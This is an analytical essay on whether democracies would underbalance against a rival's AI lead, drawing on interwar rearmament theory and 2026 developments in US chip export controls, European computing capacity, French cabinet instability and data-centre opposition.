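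In October Trump had announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its heads are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). An intelligence chief and a consumer regulator are likely to focus first on different dangers, so the task force could settle the disagreement or repeat it.

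Voters are similarly torn. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split over whether to accept falling behind other countries to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead.

Disagreement about the remedy has already affected policy. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case (ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026)). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the thinking behind sales abroad in the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), written for the Senate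 Banking Committee, arguing that America is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology, as long as Americans get the best chips first and in the largest numbers. Supporters of strict controls think the same sales help China's armed forces. Both sides want the United States to lead, but they favor nearly opposite policies. American controls loosened while leaders disagreed about them, although Trump also wanted better trade relations with Beijing.

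But there is also good evidence of domestic agreement on national security. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that its members were "of one mind" on the subject. Scott describes AI development as a race the country must win, while the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, wants to rein it in. Yet she said she had not met a single American of either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Reagan Institute's 2026 defence survey found that 57 per cent of Americans supported strict limits on selling the best AI chips to China and 36 per cent opposed them (reported in Prokerala (2026), *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*).

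American politicians can agree on denying chips to China without agreeing about AI. But this form of balancing costs voters little, since chip companies bear most of the cost. It is only an inference that politicians would still agree if voters had to pay higher taxes or electricity bills.

European governments may not know enough about AGI to agree on a response. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report for RAND Europe (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), found that the European Union's AI Office started with a budget of €46 million, less than half that of Britain's AI Security Institute. Germany had no equivalent institute. The report proposes that the European Commission order an official study of AGI, to be finished within about six months and presented to the heads of government.

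In both places, the sign to watch for is a formal assessment that ranks the dangers and leads to a budget. Britain's 1934 assessment ranked the dangers but did not lead to a budget.

### Elite cohesion

When leaders are divided into factions that control different parts of the government, a state can pursue two policies at once, as the United States appeared to do with chips in late 2026. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that the administration had approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies, while its Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms and federal investigators were looking into whether chips had reached China unlawfully.

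The president and Congress also differed in how they treated Nvidia. Huang resigned in November and soon returned. He told senators that Trump had called him twice during his absence and that Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. The Senate committee meanwhile authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had complied with export controls.

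The time it took to close one loophole gives a rough measure of delay. The 2022 controls covered chips shipped to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By then the controls were four years old, and Chinese companies were renting a great deal of computing power abroad. The role of division in this delay is an inference, and there are other possible explanations. Renting mattered much less in 2022, and it was unclear whether a law written for exported goods covered a service delivered over the internet.

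Congress moved more slowly. In July 2026 it added three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected that they threatened global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had cleared only a committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Tim Scott first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval needed to include them in the final package (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). If the package passes, it will bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months.

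The measures waited nearly five months, about as long as Taiwan's special defence budget, and a single committee chairman could have delayed them longer. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years, so attaching a measure to one is a fairly dependable way to get it passed despite a deadlock.

The dispute also does not show low cohesion in Schweller's strict sense, which requires factions that persist across issues. Scott is a Republican, as are Jim Banks, who championed the Blackwell ban, and Katie Britt and Pete Ricketts, who both challenged Huang at the hearing. All were pressing a Republican administration to tighten its policy. In September, Senate Democrats had pressed Trump on chip controls when he met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)). Politicians who oppose each other on most things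 were on the same side here. A more worrying sign would be if Congress passed the controls and the Commerce Department then used licenses to get around them.

### Government vulnerability

A government that may fall within months has little reason to start a project that will take years. Negele and colleagues put the average time to approve a new data centre in Europe at about 48 months, which is longer than most prime ministers can expect to last in a divided parliament.

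France is the obvious case of weak government, which has delayed its budgets and made savings harder. The National Assembly brought down Michel Barnier's government in December 2024. His successor, François Bayrou, proposed budget savings of about €44 billion and lost a confidence vote by 364 to 194 in September 2025. Sébastien Lecornu resigned that October, hours after naming his cabinet, and returned to office four days later. To survive, he suspended a rise in the pension age, and France adopted its 2026 budget only in February 2026.

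An insecure French government could still make ambitious plans, as Blum's did in 1936. In February 2025, under Bayrou's minority government, President Emmanuel Macron announced plans for €109 billion of investment in French AI infrastructure. Most of the money was to come from private and foreign investors, so the Assembly did not have to vote for it. Investors in data centres need only believe that the project will make money, whereas Blum depended on lenders who distrusted him. The 2026 budget, though late, also raised military spending by more than €6 billion.

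The Netherlands gives a second reason for doubt. In September 2025 a caretaker Dutch government used a Cold War law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips for cars and other products. A caretaker cabinet is about as vulnerable as a government can be, since it has already lost its majority. This one still acted boldly, perhaps because it had little left to lose. It suspended the order in November after China had blocked Nexperia's exports and European carmakers had begun to run short of chips, not because it feared losing office.

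The claim that short-lived governments slow a democracy's response on AI is therefore still mostly an inference. Direct evidence would be a case where a change of prime minister delayed a permit, a power connection or public money for computing.

### Social cohesion

Rearmament in the 1930s needed taxpayers, factory workers and conscripts. Building AI capacity needs few of these, but it needs land, water and electricity, and people who live near a proposed data centre can often stop it. Fear of unemployment could also turn voters against AI in general, and a government might then hesitate to support it even when a rival was ahead.

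Local opponents helped block or delay $64 billion of American data-centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks such disputes. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. The effect of local opposition on capacity has been observed, while the effect of concern about jobs on policy is inferred.

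The delays have not stopped the overall expansion. ABC News cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and would spend 75 per cent more in 2026. A company refused permission in one county can often build in another. Companies have fewer alternative sites in Europe, because there are bottlenecks between its national grids and many of the grids lack spare capacity.

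Opposition to a data centre is also poor evidence of low social cohesion in Schweller's sense, because neighbours who unite to keep one out may still trust each other and their institutions. A collapse of trust in the institutions that must carry out a response would be better evidence. The Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) found that the share of Americans with a great deal of trust in the military was the lowest since the survey began. But the military still ranked above other institutions, and a majority favoured higher defence spending even after hearing how it compared with other federal priorities.

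State or national resistance to data centres would be more serious than local resistance. If a state or country stopped approving data centres altogether, companies could no longer avoid opposition by building in a nearby town.

### Fiscal limits

Europe clearly has a shortage of computing power, but the reasons for it are harder to explain. In the data Negele and colleagues use, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing performance, China 14 per cent and the EU nearly 5 per cent. The data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers and over-represent government machines, so the true shares may be rather different, though a large gap would probably remain.

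The EU plans to invest €20 billion in "gigafactories", very large AI data centres. That is about 0.1 per cent of the EU's yearly GDP of €18 trillion, and less than half of what Bayrou tried to save in one French budget. American cloud companies announced plans to invest almost €300 billion in 2025 alone.

The EU also aims to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Negele and colleagues note that the United States may triple its own between 2023 and 2027. If both kept up these rates, and Europe took six years to triple, then over those six years

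American growth = 3^(6/4) ≈ 5.2 times, and European growth = 3 times.

Europe's capacity relative to America's would fall by about 42 per cent, even though Europe had met its target. Data centres also handle a lot of work besides AI, so this figure is only a rough guide to the gap in AI computing.

Public debt does not fully explain the modest plans. Germany, like France and Italy, has not tried to match American computing power, even though its government debt was only about 62 per cent of GDP at the end of 2024, compared with about 113 per cent in France and 135 per cent in Italy. In March 2025 the German parliament exempted most defence spending from the constitutional limit on borrowing and created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure, because Russia's war and doubts about American protection had made the old limit look dangerous. As in Britain after March 1938, leaders relaxed a fiscal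 rule once they were frightened enough. Debt is therefore weak grounds for expecting Europe not to respond to an AI leader it feared, although a highly indebted country such as France has less room to borrow than Germany.

Other limits resemble the British shortage of toolmakers in the 1930s, which money alone could not fix quickly. In 2023 European industry paid 158 per cent more for electricity than American industry. The EU has fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates per vacancy for advanced AI engineers. European savers also put less into funds that can wait years for a return. Pension assets were about 32 per cent of GDP in the EU in 2022, compared with 142 per cent in the United States. EU start-ups received about 6 per cent of worldwide investment in AI start-ups in the first half of 2024.

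These constraints already slow European AI. Faster permits and new power lines would be the best sign of change, because without them, projects paid for by a larger fund would face the same delays.

### Ideology

Haas's theory suggests that a democracy may refuse a useful ally because it distrusts the ally's political system. For a European government that wanted to offset American power in AI, China would be the only potential partner with comparable ambitions. Negele and colleagues point to China's material support for Russia and its use of economic dependence as a weapon. A European leader could reject a Chinese partnership on these strategic grounds alone, much as Poland had reasons besides anti-communism to keep Soviet troops out. No European government has seriously tried to form such a partnership, so the effect of ideology on it is inferred.

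If China took the lead in AI, the democracies would need one another's help, and distrust of Washington could make cooperation harder. Negele and colleagues say disputes over trade, security and technology have strained transatlantic relations. In the Reagan Institute's survey, Americans' ratings of U.S. allies all fell, although majorities still wanted to defend a NATO member under attack. But these disputes are more about policy and reliability than about principles for ordering domestic politics, so they fit Haas's theory only loosely.

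His mechanism of regime vulnerability is almost entirely absent, since few people in Washington or Paris expect an agreement with Beijing to bring a communist government to power at home. American hostility to China is also not growing steadily. Kafura (2026) reports in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* that more than half of Americans, including a growing number of Republicans, support cooperation and engagement with China.

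Ideological rivals have also accepted intrusive agreements. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Ideology would look more important if governments rejected a verifiable AI agreement for reasons unrelated to its terms.

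### Economic interest

Some companies gain from trade with a rival, and they can oppose measures that would protect the country as a whole. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two American chip designers lobbied the administration in 2026 to remove or soften the defence bill's limits on sales to China. The government also has a financial interest in such sales, because Trump required 25 per cent of the proceeds to go to the United States when he allowed sales of the H200. The state would then be raising money from sales to its rival, rather than at home to pay for balancing, and would lose that revenue if it balanced by restricting the sales.

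Companies that use the rival's technology are a second interest group that could slow a response. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American firms were adopting Chinese AI models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and worked well. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These companies would have an obvious reason to resist a wider ban, though their resistance is inferred rather than observed.

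The risk is limited because companies can download these models and run them on their own machines, where China could not switch them off. Europe's reliance on American services is more dangerous, because a company that rents a model over the internet depends on the supplier every day.

Barnett treats corporate influence as reversible but thinks society's dependence on AI would be difficult to undo. Barnett asks whether governments could restrain AI, which is a different aim from balancing. The distinction between influence and dependence is still useful, because Congress can defeat a lobby in one vote but cannot replace the software in thousands of companies that quickly.

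Companies disagree about chip controls, however. Anthropic, which makes AI models and competes with Chinese developers, has publicly supported tighter ones. Similarly, in Narizny's account of British politics, exporters to different markets wanted different alliances. The chip sellers were also losing by December, when the export limits had the approvals needed to be added to the defence bill. Economic interest had helped loosen the controls a year earlier, but it could not prevent a strong reaction.

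In the Dutch case, economic interest probably had a more direct effect. China's block on Nexperia's exports hurt carmakers within weeks, and the government suspended its order. Negele and colleagues see a similar problem with ASML, which makes chip-printing machines. The Netherlands could in theory use its exports as leverage against either great power, but China could retaliate economically, and ASML relies on American technology and staff. EU members also mostly control their own exports, so one country's companies could undercut another's sanctions. Exemptions for particular companies in the final American chip rules would be a good indication of how much influence sellers still have.

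### Where the interwar comparison breaks down

Private investors fund most AI capacity, whereas governments paid for nearly all military aircraft, tanks and warships in the 1930s. The five companies' capital spending is expected to reach about $700 billion in 2026. They spend it around the world, and not all of it on AI, but no parliament had to raise a tax to pay for it. A country with a weak government and reluctant taxpayers can therefore become powerful in AI, which one would not expect from Schweller's account of extraction.

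But a private data centre adds to a state's power only if the state can use it. As a rough model, let *P* be the computing power a government owns, *F* the amount private firms own on its territory, and *a* the share of private capacity it could direct in an emergency. Its usable capacity is

*U* = *P* + *a* × *F*.

In an invented example, one country has a *P* of 1, an *F* of 100 and an *a* of 0.05, which gives it a usable capacity of 6. A second country with a *P* of 5, an *F* of 10 and an *a* of 0.5 has far fewer chips in total but a usable capacity of 10. National wealth would not be the same as government power, as in the United States in the late nineteenth century. Governments now need to extract cooperation more often than money, through contracts, licences or emergency laws.

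This gives companies' interests more weight than they had in the 1930s. British aircraft makers could lobby for orders, but the Air Ministry was by far their largest customer. Nvidia and the cloud companies sell mainly to private buyers, many of them abroad, and can decide where to build. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that Trump announced the task force after meeting the heads of the country's largest AI companies. Consulting them was not improper, but a government that relies on a few companies for its AI capacity will find it hard to overrule them.

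Private investors can also withdraw their money. Nvidia had lost more than $2 trillion in market value by early December 2026 after reaching a record high in October. If investors lost faith in AI, companies might cut their building plans even if government policy stayed the same. Blum faced the same problem, but he could borrow for arms by protecting lenders against a fall in the franc. A government facing a collapse in AI investment would have to guarantee the companies' income or build the data centres itself. It would then need taxes and votes, as in the interwar model, just when the country most needed capacity.

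### Ranking the conditions

The table ranks the conditions by how strong the evidence is that they would slow a response.

| Rank | Condition | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Economic interest | Chip sellers lobbied against controls, and the Dutch retreated over Nexperia after carmakers ran short | Firms that use a rival's models would resist a ban |
| 2 | Elite consensus | The United States loosened chip controls while its leaders disagreed about the remedy | Disagreement about AI's dangers would delay costlier measures |
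| 3 | Fiscal and other resource limits | Permits, electricity and scarce capital hold back European computing | Public debt would prevent a larger effort |
| 4 | Elite cohesion | The president and Congress pursued conflicting chip policies | Division explains the four-year delay over rented chips |
| 5 | Social cohesion | Local opponents delayed data centres | Fear of job losses would weaken national support |
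| 6 | Government vulnerability | French budgets came late | Short-lived cabinets would neglect AI |
| 7 | Ideology | Little beyond general distrust | Distrust would block a coalition that states needed |

The conditions ranked second and third are close. The European shortages are better documented than the effects of American disagreement, but they would slow even a united government, so only part of the gap counts as underbalancing. Social cohesion could also rank above elite cohesion if local opposition spread, since Congress seems to be overcoming its divisions over chips. Ideology comes last because no democracy has yet needed an ideological rival's help against an AI leader. Britain's distrust of Moscow similarly did it little harm before 1938, when few people in government thought they needed the Soviet Union.
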